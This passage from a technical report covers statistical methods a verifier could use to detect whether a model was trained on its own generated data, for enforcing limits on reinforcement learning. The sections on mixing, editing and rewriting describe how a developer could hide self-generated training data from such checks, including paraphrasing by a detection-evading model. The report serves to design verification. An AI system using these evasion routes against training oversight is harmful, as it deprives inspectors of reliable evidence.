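The most important filter for the 10,000 solutions is whether the code works. If the model assigned the highest probabilities to the working solutions, filtering would push their excess below zero.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more often correct, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families and six benchmarks, including one of programming problems. Across a whole benchmark, they usually were, and the relationship was strongest in mathematics. It reversed for base models (those with no training after pretraining) on a test of following formatting instructions. Among several answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation between probability and correctness was often weak and about as likely to be negative as positive.

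Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar pattern in five recent open models on mathematics and science questions. Their certainty measures, which describe how concentrated the model's predictions are, separated easy questions from hard ones better than right answers from wrong ones. Among answers to a single question, entropy separated right from wrong about as well as guessing, or worse, for four of the five models. All the measures worked fairly well for the fifth, a small Gemma model.

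Comparisons within a prompt are the relevant ones for the verifier. A filter that keeps mostly answers to easy questions lowers both surprisal and entropy, so subtracting entropy from surprisal removes most of the effect. The weak correlations within prompts therefore suggest that correctness checks have little effect on the test. This evidence is indirect because neither study did the subtraction, and the results for the small Gemma model show that the effect may depend on the model.

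Few published papers measure the samples that training would keep. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their own correct answers, which ranged from 0.905 for Llama 3.1 8B on coding problems to 0.936 for a small Qwen math model. It gives no figure for the wrong answers, so these averages can't show how filtering changed the probabilities.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) selected for likelihood itself by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer with the model and tending to keep the more probable versions. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 50% to 75%, nearly the 79% achieved with reinforcement learning. Under the original model, the resulting answers had clearly higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, while answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning had even higher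 likelihoods that were closely bunched.

If a prover generated training data with a method like Karan and Du's, the data would probably fail a two-sided test at a temperature of 1. The failure would come mostly from the sampling, not the selection, because Karan and Du drew their candidate text at a temperature of 0.25. The verifier would have to account for that temperature before scoring, and the match would still be only approximate, because favoring likely whole answers differs from favoring likely tokens one at a time.

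## Mixing and editing: when self-generated data goes unnoticed

Filtering changes which of the model's samples reach the training set, but each one is still written entirely by the model. Mixing and editing are harder for the verifier, who must then score text from two authors together. A large purchased collection may contain a few self-generated samples, an external sample may contain a few self-generated passages, or all the self-generated data may fall in a few segments of the training run. An average over all the data hides each of these cases. Measuring smaller portions separately can reveal them, but it also creates more chances for false alarms.

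### A few samples in a large collection

Suppose the model wrote 100 of the 10,000 solutions and a publisher wrote the rest. With the illustrative excess of 0.3 nats per token for external text, the average excess of the collection falls from 0.300 to 0.297. Over five million tokens, the standard error of the average is about 0.0004, which is small enough to measure this difference. But the verifier would also have to know the average without the 100 solutions, and a different mix of programmers or topics could easily move it by more than 0.003.

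Scoring each solution separately avoids this problem. A 500-token solution by the model has an excess near zero no matter how many external solutions are mixed in, while the excess of an external solution is about eight standard errors from zero. The verifier doesn't need to score many solutions. If the model wrote 1% of them, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of the model's is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

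The false alarm rate then limits how small a share of self-generated data the verifier can detect. With the error rates assumed earlier (1% false alarms, 90% of the model's solutions caught), the verifier expects three flags among 300 solutions if the publisher wrote everything and between five and six if the model wrote 1%. A collection written entirely by the publisher would produce six or more flags about 8% of the time. If the verifier scores all 10,000 solutions, the expected counts are 100 and 189. That gap is too large to attribute to chance if the false alarm rate is 1%, but at a rate of 1.9%, a collection written entirely by the publisher would also produce about 189 flags.

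Suppose the verifier has 300 solutions that are certainly external and the test flags three of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, is

share = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

A flag rate of 1.89% gives an estimated share of 1.9% if the false alarm rate is 0.2%, 1.0% if it is 1%, and zero if it is 1.9%. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) makes this adjustment for false alarms in scientific papers because its estimator detected machine-written text even in papers from before language models were in common use.

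A false alarm rate measured on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained classifiers in two ways to recognize machine-written text. The conventionally trained classifiers did slightly better on student essays from the paper's own dataset. On essays from other sources, their lowest false alarm rate was 91.41%, compared with 0.66% for the others, and both caught about 85% of the machine text. These classifiers don't score likelihoods, but a verifier who measured false alarms on textbook solutions and then tested a publisher's contest solutions would take the same risk.

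Requiring two different tests to agree can greatly lower the false alarm rate. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set GPTZero, a commercial detector, and Binoculars so that each flagged about 1% of English articles from before March 2022. Among the 2,965 older articles, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars 31, with none in common, which suggests that requiring agreement gives a false alarm rate below about 0.1%. Among 2,909 articles created in August 2024, GPTZero flagged 156 and Binoculars 96, with 45 in common. Requiring agreement would also miss more machine-written text than either test alone. The improvement depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes, so a verifier would benefit less from combining two scores that both come from surprisal.

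### Detecting rare deviations

Statisticians have studied how to tell whether a few unusual cases are present among thousands of ordinary ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, start from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" asks whether the number of significant results is itself significant. Donoho and Jin apply the idea at every level up to a limit and keep the largest value:

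HC = largest value over *α* of √*n* × (share of p-values below *α* − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*))

A p-value is the chance that an ordinary case would score at least as extremely as the one observed, and *n* is the number of tests.

Suppose a prover declares 10,000 rollouts of 64 tokens each, but 100 of them are external. At a σ of 0.8, each sample's excess has a standard error of 0.1, so the external ones lie about three standard errors above zero. The average over the whole collection is also three standard errors above zero, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. About 13.5 samples should score more than three standard errors above zero by chance. About half of the external ones also do, which brings the count to 63, more than 13 standard deviations above the expected number. Higher criticism searches for the cutoff where the count is the most standard deviations above expectation, so the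 verifier doesn't need to know the number of external samples or the size of their deviation in advance.

Donoho and Jin also work out which mixtures any test can detect. They write the share of unusual cases as *n*^(−*β*) and the deviation of each, in standard errors, as √(2*r* ln *n*). As *n* grows, detection becomes certain if *r* is larger than

- *β* − ½, when *β* is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − *β*))², when *β* is between ¾ and 1

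and impossible if *r* is smaller. Ten unusual samples among 10,000 is a share of *n*^(−0.75), so the limit for *r* is 0.25 and each sample must deviate by about 2.1 standard errors. For thirty samples the figure is about 1.5, and for three it is 2.8. Higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does. A test that looks only at the single most extreme score needs a larger deviation when the unusual cases are relatively common, about 1.7 for the thirty. These limits describe very large collections of independent samples, so a real collection would need somewhat stronger deviations.

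The verifier can sometimes establish that a collection is mixed without being able to identify the unusual samples. In Donoho and Jin's analysis, the region where a test can detect deviations is larger than the region where it can also estimate them. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) likewise derives separate limits for detecting that a text contains surviving watermarked tokens and for locating them. Detection alone might be enough for an inspector who only needs a reason to request more records.

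Higher criticism is harder to apply to the 10,000 purchased solutions because it requires knowing how ordinary cases score. For declared rollouts, the verifier can work this out from the checkpoint's own predictions. Ordinary purchased solutions have external authors, so the verifier has to learn how they score from reference solutions. The p-value of a suspect solution is then the share of reference solutions that score at least as close to zero, and with 300 references the smallest p-value is about 1 in 301. In an honest collection of 10,000, about 33 solutions on average would score closer to zero than every reference, and the number could easily be 70 or 80 if the references happened to include no unusually model-like solution. With 3,000 references, the average falls to about three.

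### Estimating a share without judging any sample

An estimate of the overall share doesn't require a verdict on each text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the peer reviews at AI conferences ChatGPT had written or heavily altered. They model a collection as a mixture

(1 − *α*) × *P* + *α* × *Q*

where *P* is the distribution of human reviews, *Q* that of machine reviews, and *α* the machine share. To estimate *P*, they used reviews from one conference between 2018 and 2022. To estimate *Q*, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. They reduced each sentence to the set of adjectives in it, and then chose the *α* that made the new reviews most probable.

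Suppose "meticulous" appeared in 1% of human-written sentences and 10% of machine-written ones. If it appeared in 1.9% of the new sentences, the machine-written share would be (1.9 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 10%. The full method combines the evidence from all the adjectives.

On mixtures of known composition, with *α* between 0% and 25%, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. The best alternative, which classified texts one at a time, was off by up to 11.2 points. For real reviews, the method estimated that 10.6% of sentences at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023 were heavily altered. But it also estimated 1.6% to 2.4% for reviews from before ChatGPT existed, when the true share was zero, and a 1% share is smaller than this error. In the "meticulous" example, a 1% share would raise the word's frequency from 1% to 1.09%, and people's own word choice could drift by that much.

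Such estimates also depend heavily on the reference texts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two mixture estimates, 35% and 18%, for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. The two studies used different models and prompts to generate their machine-written reference texts.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share of machine-assisted papers without using machine-generated reference texts. They track 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT's release and extend each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often people would have used it. If *p* is the predicted share of papers containing a word and *q* is the actual share, the machine-assisted share is at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against a predicted 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67,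 or 25%, were machine-assisted. Using many words at once makes the bound tighter, and in simulations the result was within two percentage points of the true share. They estimate that 89% of full papers were machine-assisted at the end of 2025.

Earlier estimates were far lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares published figures and estimates that around 10% of papers in 2024 contained LLM-assisted text, while Holzwarth and colleagues put the 2024 figure at 52% for full papers. If LLM use grew similarly in purchased coding solutions, a verifier should expect most of the recent external data to contain some machine-written text, usually from other companies' models.

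Unlike Liang and colleagues, a verifier can compute *Q* exactly from the checkpoint. The verifier is still uncertain about *P*, where even a small error matters. If the publisher's programmers have an average excess of 0.29 nats and the verifier assumes 0.30, the calculation gives a machine share of 3% for a collection that contains no machine-generated text. An estimated share of 30% would still be strong evidence that the collection contains some.

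### Passages inside a sample

A 2,000-token document with one 500-token passage written by the model has an average excess of 0.225 nats, more than twelve standard errors from zero. The verifier would correctly conclude that the checkpoint didn't write the whole document, but it would miss the passage. It can address this by computing the excess over windows, as grail did by scoring a rollout's opening separately.

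Window length matters a great deal. In the table, the verifier splits a 2,000-token external document into non-overlapping windows and flags any window whose excess is within two standard errors of zero. The illustrative values are the same as before.

| Window, in tokens | Standard error | Chance that one external window looks self-generated | Chance of at least one in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
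| 50 | 0.113 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0.080 | 4% | 56% |
| 200 | 0.057 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 0.040 | under 1 in 10 million | under 1 in a million |

Windows of 200 tokens or more keep false alarms rare, but a self-generated passage has to fill most of a window to be detected reliably. If the passage covers half of a 200-token window, the excess in that window is 0.15, and the verifier flags the window only about a quarter of the time. As with whole samples, the verifier should leave windows of boilerplate undecided.

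A single sentence is usually too short for a likelihood test to classify reliably. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2023) looks for human-written sentences in articles generated by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method computes each sentence's average surprisal under a smaller open model, gets a p-value by comparing it with the surprisal of machine-written sentences of the same length, and combines the p-values with higher criticism. Sentences of about ten tokens or fewer gave no useful signal. The method still had some power when people had written only 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article.

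In a more realistic trial, a human editor added, rephrased or removed sentences in 18 machine-written biographies. With Phi-2 as the scoring model, the method flagged 12 of the edited biographies at the 5% level. It also flagged three of the 18 unedited ones, when about one would be expected by chance. Kashtan and Kipnis call detecting machine text inside human text the mirror image of their problem and expect much of their analysis to carry over. In that case, the verifier has the model's weights but must learn from reference texts what the surrounding human text looks like.

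Word-by-word mixtures are even harder to detect. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an experiment by Su and colleagues (2025) in which probability-based detectors had an average F1 score of 0.462 on texts that people and models wrote together at the level of words. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught, and a perfect score is 1. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) argues that even wholly machine-written text contains spans that look human, and proves that detection becomes easier as the share of these spans falls. If half the tokens carry no evidence, the average gap halves, and the verifier needs four times as many tokens for the same certainty.

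### A few segments of the run

Suppose a transcript has 100 segments between checkpoints, and the model wrote half of the data in two of them and none in the others. The model's share of the data over the whole run is 1%, as in the example of the 100 solutions, but here the verifier can do much better by testing each segment separately.

Scoring five randomly chosen segments in full would miss both affected segments 90% of the time. Scoring ten samples from every segment takes only 1,000 samples. With the usual error rates, a segment with no self-generated data gets three or more flags about once in 9,000 times, while an affected segment does so 91% of the time. If the verifier suspects every segment with three or more flags, it will find at least one of the two affected segments 99% of the time and has about a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting at least one other segment. Counting only the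 total flags across the same 1,000 samples gives much weaker evidence, because the verifier would expect 19 flags, compared with 10 if there were no self-generated data.

The protocol of Choi and colleagues already scores about 1% of every segment under that segment's own preceding checkpoint, so this adds little work.

### A few edited tokens

The five tokens of "Sort the numbers first." have an average surprisal of 0.71 and a median of 0.69. Suppose someone changes "numbers" to "figures", which the model gave a probability of 0.0003. The surprisal of that token rises to 8.11 and the average to 2.15, while the median stays at 0.69. (A real model would also change its predictions for the words that follow.)

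The same thing happens in longer texts. If an editor replaces 25 tokens of a 500-token solution, and the replacements have a surprisal of 8 nats where the originals averaged 0.5, the average excess rises by 0.375 nats. That is more than the 0.3 assumed for external text, so the basic test would attribute the solution to another author although the model wrote 95% of it. The median excess barely changes, because it is now roughly the 53rd percentile of the untouched tokens.

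The median is robust because a few extreme values can't move it far. The verifier can't compare the median surprisal directly with the entropy, since the two differ even for unedited text. But it can estimate the median expected for the model's own text by sampling substitute tokens from the model's predictions at each position, which doesn't require another forward pass.

*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much edits weaken a test that adds up evidence. The experiments used watermarked text, in which a secret key determines the random numbers behind each token, and scored 400 tokens at a time with a 1% false alarm rate. The standard test caught 87.8% of the unedited texts. It caught 64.7% after random synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens, and 30.2% after worst-case edits to 5% of the tokens.

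Their own test compares the whole distribution of the tokens' p-values with what unmarked text would produce, much as higher criticism does, but ignores the most extreme values. They prove that it can detect weaker signals than any test based on a sum. If only about 6% of a 10,000-token text still carried the watermark, a sum-based test could detect it only if the model's most likely token at each position left roughly 16% of the probability to other tokens. The best test would need only about 2.5%. These figures ignore constants, so only the difference between them is meaningful.

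The result applies fairly directly to a seed search, which also counts matches between tokens and random numbers. If the edits only replace tokens, most of the unedited tokens should still match the right seed, but after insertions or deletions the verifier would have to realign the sequence. The result applies less directly to surprisal, because the surprisal of an edited token depends on the editor, whereas the behavior of an edited token in a watermark test is known exactly because the token is unrelated to the key.

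Robust measures such as the median also discard evidence. Suppose the publisher's excess of 0.3 nats came entirely from 4% of the tokens, each 7.5 nats more surprising than expected. An external solution would then have nearly the same median as the model's own solutions and would look like an edited rollout. If external text instead differs a little at many tokens, the median separates external solutions from the model's own. The verifier can check which case holds by computing both the average and the median on reference solutions. When the average points to an external author but the median points to the model, the right label is probably "undecided".

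### Rewriting by another model

When a second model rewrites a text, nearly every token changes, so neither the median nor a window helps. The published evidence comes from detectors of machine-written prose. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, collected more than six million texts by 11 models, with 11 kinds of alteration, and measured what share of machine texts each detector caught. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, used a sample of these texts and a stricter false alarm rate. Both studies used rewrites from the same 11-billion-weight model, fine-tuned to reword text.

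| Study and false alarm rate | Detector | Original | Rewritten | Synonyms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues, 5% | Binoculars | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| Dugan and colleagues, 5% | GLTR (token ranks) | 63% | 47% | 31% |
| Shill and Nandi, 1% | Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Shill and Nandi, 1% | Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Shill and Nandi, 1% | Average surprisal | 21% | 6% | 9% |

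Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms weakened the better detectors more than having a model rewrite the whole text, likely because the rewriting model also chooses probable words, so its output still looks machine-written. However, Shill and Nandi cite work by Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) in which a rewriting model built to avoid detection cut the average detection rate to 0.1%.

The figures for ordinary rewriting therefore greatly overstate how well the inspector can do. Binoculars still detects 68% of the texts because it tests for any machine author, but the inspector needs to know whether one particular checkpoint wrote them. After rewriting, the excess surprisal mostly reflects the rewriter's choices. Shill and Nandi ran 100 human and 100 machine texts through the rewriter and scored the results with Fast-DetectGPT. The gap between the groups' average scores shrank from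 4.80 to 1.18, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The remaining trace of the original author was weak, and it separated humans from machines in general, not one model from another.

Honest publishers also use language models to rewrite text. Shill and Nandi set the detectors to flag 1% of untouched human texts. When the same model rewrote human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. A publisher whose staff wrote every solution and then had a model tidy the explanations would look suspicious because of the tidying alone. Most earlier tests altered only machine texts, so they could not have shown this effect. Shill and Nandi cite an exception, Saha and Feizi (2025), in which light editing by a language model raised the share of human texts that GLTR flagged from 6.8% to 40.9%.

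Some alterations are easy to reverse, though cleaning the text can't undo synonym swaps or rewriting. Invisible characters inserted between letters change the tokens completely without changing how the text looks. With these in place, a test based on average surprisal falsely flagged 98% of human texts. Deleting them and standardizing the remaining characters restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought the false alarm rate back down to 1%. A verifier should therefore score a cleaned copy of each committed sample as well as the original tokens.

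### What rewriting costs the prover

Rewriting probably adds little computation. If the prover made 160,000 attempts of 500 tokens each and kept 10,000, it generated 80 million tokens. Rewriting the kept solutions with a model of the same size would generate another five million, about 6% more, and a smaller model would use less compute. The prover would also have to rerun the software tests, because rewriting may break a program.

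The loss of meaning may be a larger problem. Shill and Nandi measured how close altered texts stayed to the originals, with 1 meaning the same. Synonym swaps scored 0.92 and rewriting 0.87. They measured prose, where a small shift in meaning is often harmless, but in a proof or a program, one changed condition can make the answer wrong. Testing the programs would remove the broken ones, but it wouldn't catch an explanation that no longer fits its code.

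The effect on training is harder to judge. Rewritten samples would steadily push the weights toward the rewriter's habits, as a publisher's text would, whereas the pushes from the model's own samples mostly cancel. The prover would also be training on text that the current weights would not have generated, so it couldn't use the standard reinforcement-learning formulas without a correction. But rewording preserves the approach that solved the problem, which may be most of what the prover wanted the model to learn. If so, rewriting would make training somewhat less efficient but still serve the prover's purpose.

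A rule against training on self-generated data would also need to specify whether it covers solutions that the model worked out but another model reworded. The substance of such a solution is self-generated but the wording is not, and a likelihood test can only measure the wording.

### Asking where the data came from

Records of origin don't depend on wording, so they can supplement scoring when solutions may have been rewritten. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random portion of the data to its source, and the arithmetic is the same as for scoring. If 1% of the solutions have no genuine source, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Tracing takes human effort, so the verifier might start with the solutions that scored closest to zero and then add a random selection.

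In the Wikipedia study, Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories and account logs behind the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Several came from the same users. Eight promoted businesses or other organizations, and users had openly described three as translations. All the articles had high scores, and only the records showed which users were translating and which were advertising. For coding solutions, the equivalent records would be drafts, version histories, payment records and the programmers' names.

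Dates are especially useful. If the publisher gave a third party a hash of the solutions before the prover began the run, no checkpoint from that run could have written them. The prover's earlier models still could have, which is a reason to ask for drafts as well.

A supplier who cooperates with the prover could forge all of this, as Baker and colleagues warn. To check, the verifier could ask some of the named programmers to solve a few new problems under supervision and compare the excess surprisal of those solutions with that of the delivered ones. People may write differently when watched, so a modest difference would mean little. But if the supervised solutions averaged 0.3 nats and the delivered ones averaged zero, the publisher would need to explain the difference.

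## What a match says about the training method

If the 10,000 solutions match the preceding checkpoint, that indicates the checkpoint generated them. Whether the training broke a rule against reinforcement learning also depends on how the developer used them. A developer can train a model on its own text without any reward, and can optimize a reward using text that the model didn't write.

| | A task reward drives the training | No task reward |
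|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the data | Reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on the model's successful attempts | On-policy distillation; self-distillation; rehearsing old skills on the model's own answers |
| Someone else wrote the data | Offline reinforcement learning; preference training on other models' answers | Pretraining; fine-tuning on purchased solutions |

A likelihood test can help the verifier choose between the rows, while the rule concerns the columns.

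### A teacher that grades every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from October 2025, gives a simple recipe. The student generates rollouts exactly as it would in reinforcement learning. The teacher then processes each rollout once, and the training program multiplies the push from each token by

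log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

Suppose that after "Sort", the student gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "your" 0.2, while the teacher gives each 0.5. The multiplier is −0.47 when the student writes "the" and +0.92 when it writes "your", so training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the finished program works.

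Rollouts from on-policy distillation have the same excess surprisal as those from reinforcement learning, because both methods sample them in the same way. The training code is also nearly identical. Thinking Machines Lab describes its version of distillation as a one-line change to some reinforcement-learning code. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a final distillation stage that reuses the reinforcement-learning formula and changes only the multiplier.

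On-policy distillation is now common, at least among developers who publish their methods. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds it in the reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten specialized teachers. One reason is that distillation can take less compute than reinforcement learning. According to figures Thinking Machines Lab takes from the Qwen3 report, a student reached 74.4% on a mathematics contest after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

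Some developers use both the teacher's grades and rewards for the outcome. According to the survey, MiMo's recipe can mix the two. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that offers distillation alone or combined with reinforcement learning. This kind of distillation is also spreading to earlier stages of training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from a text collection for up to 512 tokens and a teacher grades the continuations. A verifier would have to score each continuation separately from the passage before it.

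A match in a 2026 training run could therefore easily come from distillation, though rewards may still have played a part earlier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the stage in which the previous model learned several kinds of task by reinforcement learning. But it used more than ten teachers, each trained with GRPO in its own specialty. If the prover handed over only the final model's training transcript, the verifier would find self-generated data and no reward, although rewards had shaped what the teachers passed on.

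Distillation can pass on much of what a model learned through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, while the reinforcement learning had taken 70. An inspector who worries about what rewards teach a model should therefore worry about distillation too, and an approved list of techniques like the one Scher and colleagues draft would have to name it.

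### Learning from its own answers

The teacher can also be the same model with extra information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question without help. The teacher, in practice a running average of the model's recent weights, has an expert's worked example added to its prompt. In a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them with the example, a gap that training narrows.

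Shenfeld and colleagues' method uses no explicit reward, but they show that it is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit one. The implicit reward for an answer is how much more likely the worked example makes it. A rule that bans "optimizing a reward" would therefore need to define that phrase. It could ban rewards for completing a task, or it could ban any training that multiplies each sample's update by a score, which would also cover distillation.

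*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a different, older method also abbreviated SDFT. The model gets a question and a reference answer, writes its own version of the answer, and then trains on that version. The model wrote this text, but much of its content comes from the reference. If the verifier scores the text with only the question as the prompt, ideas taken from the reference may have low likelihood, as with STaR's hints.

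Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned a model on its own solutions, without a separate teacher. The model wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, and didn't check whether any solutions were correct. The share of new problems that Qwen3-30B solved in one attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

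This is close to an innocent version of the inspector's scenario, and the basic test could miss it. Zhang and colleagues sampled one model at a temperature of 1.2 without truncation. With the illustrative σ of 0.8, that raises the excess surprisal by about 0.13 nats, or 3.6 standard errors for a 500-token solution, so a verifier who assumed a temperature of 1 would attribute the solution to another source. For Qwen3-30B they used a temperature of 1.6, which raises the excess, and a top-p of 0.8, which lowers it. Checking the solution for tokens that the truncation should have ruled out would give better evidence there than the average excess.

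Changing the sampling settings seems to matter to the method. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unaltered samples at a temperature of 1, and every practical learning rate made the model worse at following instructions. They suggest this may be because each batch differs by chance from what the model would write on average. Training on it shifts the weights slightly, so later batches no longer come from the current model.

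A developer has little reason to fine-tune a model on an unselected set of its own temperature-1 samples. If the training solutions match the model's own samples at that temperature, the verifier might suspect that someone selected them for success. This is an inference from one experiment, and it has an exception, because developers legitimately mix a model's old answers into new training data to keep it from forgetting skills.

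Thinking Machines Lab used the original model's outputs to preserve its existing skills while training Qwen3-8B on a set of company documents. Training on the documents alone cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the data consisted of the original model's answers to general chat prompts, the score fell only to 79%. Distillation with the original model as teacher then raised it to 83%. *GLM-5* applies the same idea on a larger scale, using checkpoints from earlier training stages as teachers. Data written by an earlier version would match that version best, so the verifier should score the data under older checkpoints as well as the preceding one.

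### Rewards for text that someone else wrote

The lack of a match doesn't rule out reward-driven training. In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns from a fixed collection of attempts and their rewards without making new attempts, and other models or people may have written the whole collection. Li lists expert demonstrations and stores of old rollouts among the sources that the verl training library can handle. To correct for the difference between the model and the original writer, the training program weights each token by the current model's probability divided by the writer's. If the current model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "your" 0.2, and the writer used them equally often, the weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

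These weights multiply over a long text. In Li's example, an average ratio of 1.1 per token grows to about 13,780 after 100 tokens. Capping each token's weight prevents this growth but introduces a bias that can increase with the square of the text's length. For human text, nobody knows the author's probabilities. These problems give developers a practical reason to optimize rewards on fresh rollouts, so reward-driven training of language models will probably produce a match in most cases.

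Preference training is an exception. The developer starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, then trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If another model wrote both answers, neither will match. Some methods pair the model's own answers with answers from another source. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes one called SPIN, which contrasts fixed demonstrations with answers from the previous version of the model. The verifier should score the two answers in a pair separately, because only one of them might be self-generated. *GLM-5* also describes adding expert human answers to one reinforcement-learning stage, to keep the model's answers from sounding too machine-written.

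Corrado and Hanna (2026), in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, separate the algorithm from the source of its data in another way. Their starting point is that a small on-policy batch can mislead. Suppose a model chooses equally often between an action worth 20 and one worth 15, but happens to take the better action only four times in ten. The update is then proportional to

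0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 15 = −1

which makes the better action less likely. Their method, PROPS, collects data with a second sampler that starts as a copy of the model. The method keeps adjusting this sampler to favor actions that are underrepresented in the data so far. Each new action comes from a deliberately different distribution, but the batch as a whole matches the current model more closely than the model's own samples would. The batch can even include data from older versions.

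Corrado and Hanna found that PROPS made learning more efficient on simulated robots and on tasks with a fixed set of actions. Nobody appears to have used it to train a language model. If someone did, the average excess surprisal over a whole batch should be close to zero, perhaps closer than ordinary sampling would make it. If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.8, ten ordinary draws from the same context will produce it exactly eight times only 30% of the time, whereas a PROPS-like sampler would aim for eight every time. A verifier could check whether the averages vary less between batches than ordinary sampling would produce. But long texts almost never repeat the same context, so the correction, and the trace it leaves, would probably be much weaker than in this example.

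### Scoring agent transcripts

An agent's transcript alternates between text the model wrote, such as reasoning and commands, and text it received, such as error messages, web pages and file contents. Suppose a 2,000-token transcript contains 500 tokens written by the model, with an average excess of zero, and 1,500 tokens of tool output, with an average excess of 0.4 nats. The average over the whole transcript is then 0.3 nats, the level assumed earlier for external text.

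The verifier should therefore leave the tool outputs in the context but exclude them from the average. Tool outputs also drop out of the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Li shows that when a program compares how likely two models were to produce a transcript, the environment's probabilities are the same for both and cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the model's own choices. Scoring each of the model's turns separately before pooling the scores would also reveal transcripts in which a person or a teacher model took over for a few steps.

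The verifier has to score each turn with the context the model saw when it wrote that turn, which can differ from the full log. In ordinary conversations, DeepSeek-V4 discards its earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, but it keeps all of it in conversations that involve tools. If the verifier included the discarded reasoning when scoring a chat, it would compute the wrong probabilities for later turns. The tokens can also differ, and *GLM-5* describes a gateway that avoids this by passing the agent's exact tokens to the training program.

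If the model's turns average near zero across thousands of transcripts while the tool outputs vary widely in both directions, the natural explanation is that this model, or a close relative, acted through tools and the developer trained on the resulting transcripts. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested on real training data. The alternation between model turns and tool outputs is much weaker evidence on its own, because developers also train on agent transcripts from other sources. For instance, *GLM-5* reports adding synthetic agent trajectories well before its reinforcement-learning stages.

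Even a clear match on the model's turns wouldn't show that training used a reward, because on-policy distillation can also train agents. *GLM-5* reports building more than 10,000 software-engineering environments whose results a program can check, and graded tasks like these suggest a reward. But the verifier would have to find the grading program to confirm this.

### What to ask for after a match

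A match could be a false alarm, so it is mainly a reason to ask for more records. The most useful records are probably the code that computes the multipliers and the stored multipliers for a few hundred samples. Those multipliers show the training method fairly directly.

| Training method | Multiplier for each token of one sample |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The same for every sample |
| GRPO, two of eight attempts correct | +1.73 throughout a correct attempt, −0.58 throughout a wrong one |
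| On-policy distillation | Changes from token to token, such as −0.47 and then +0.92 |

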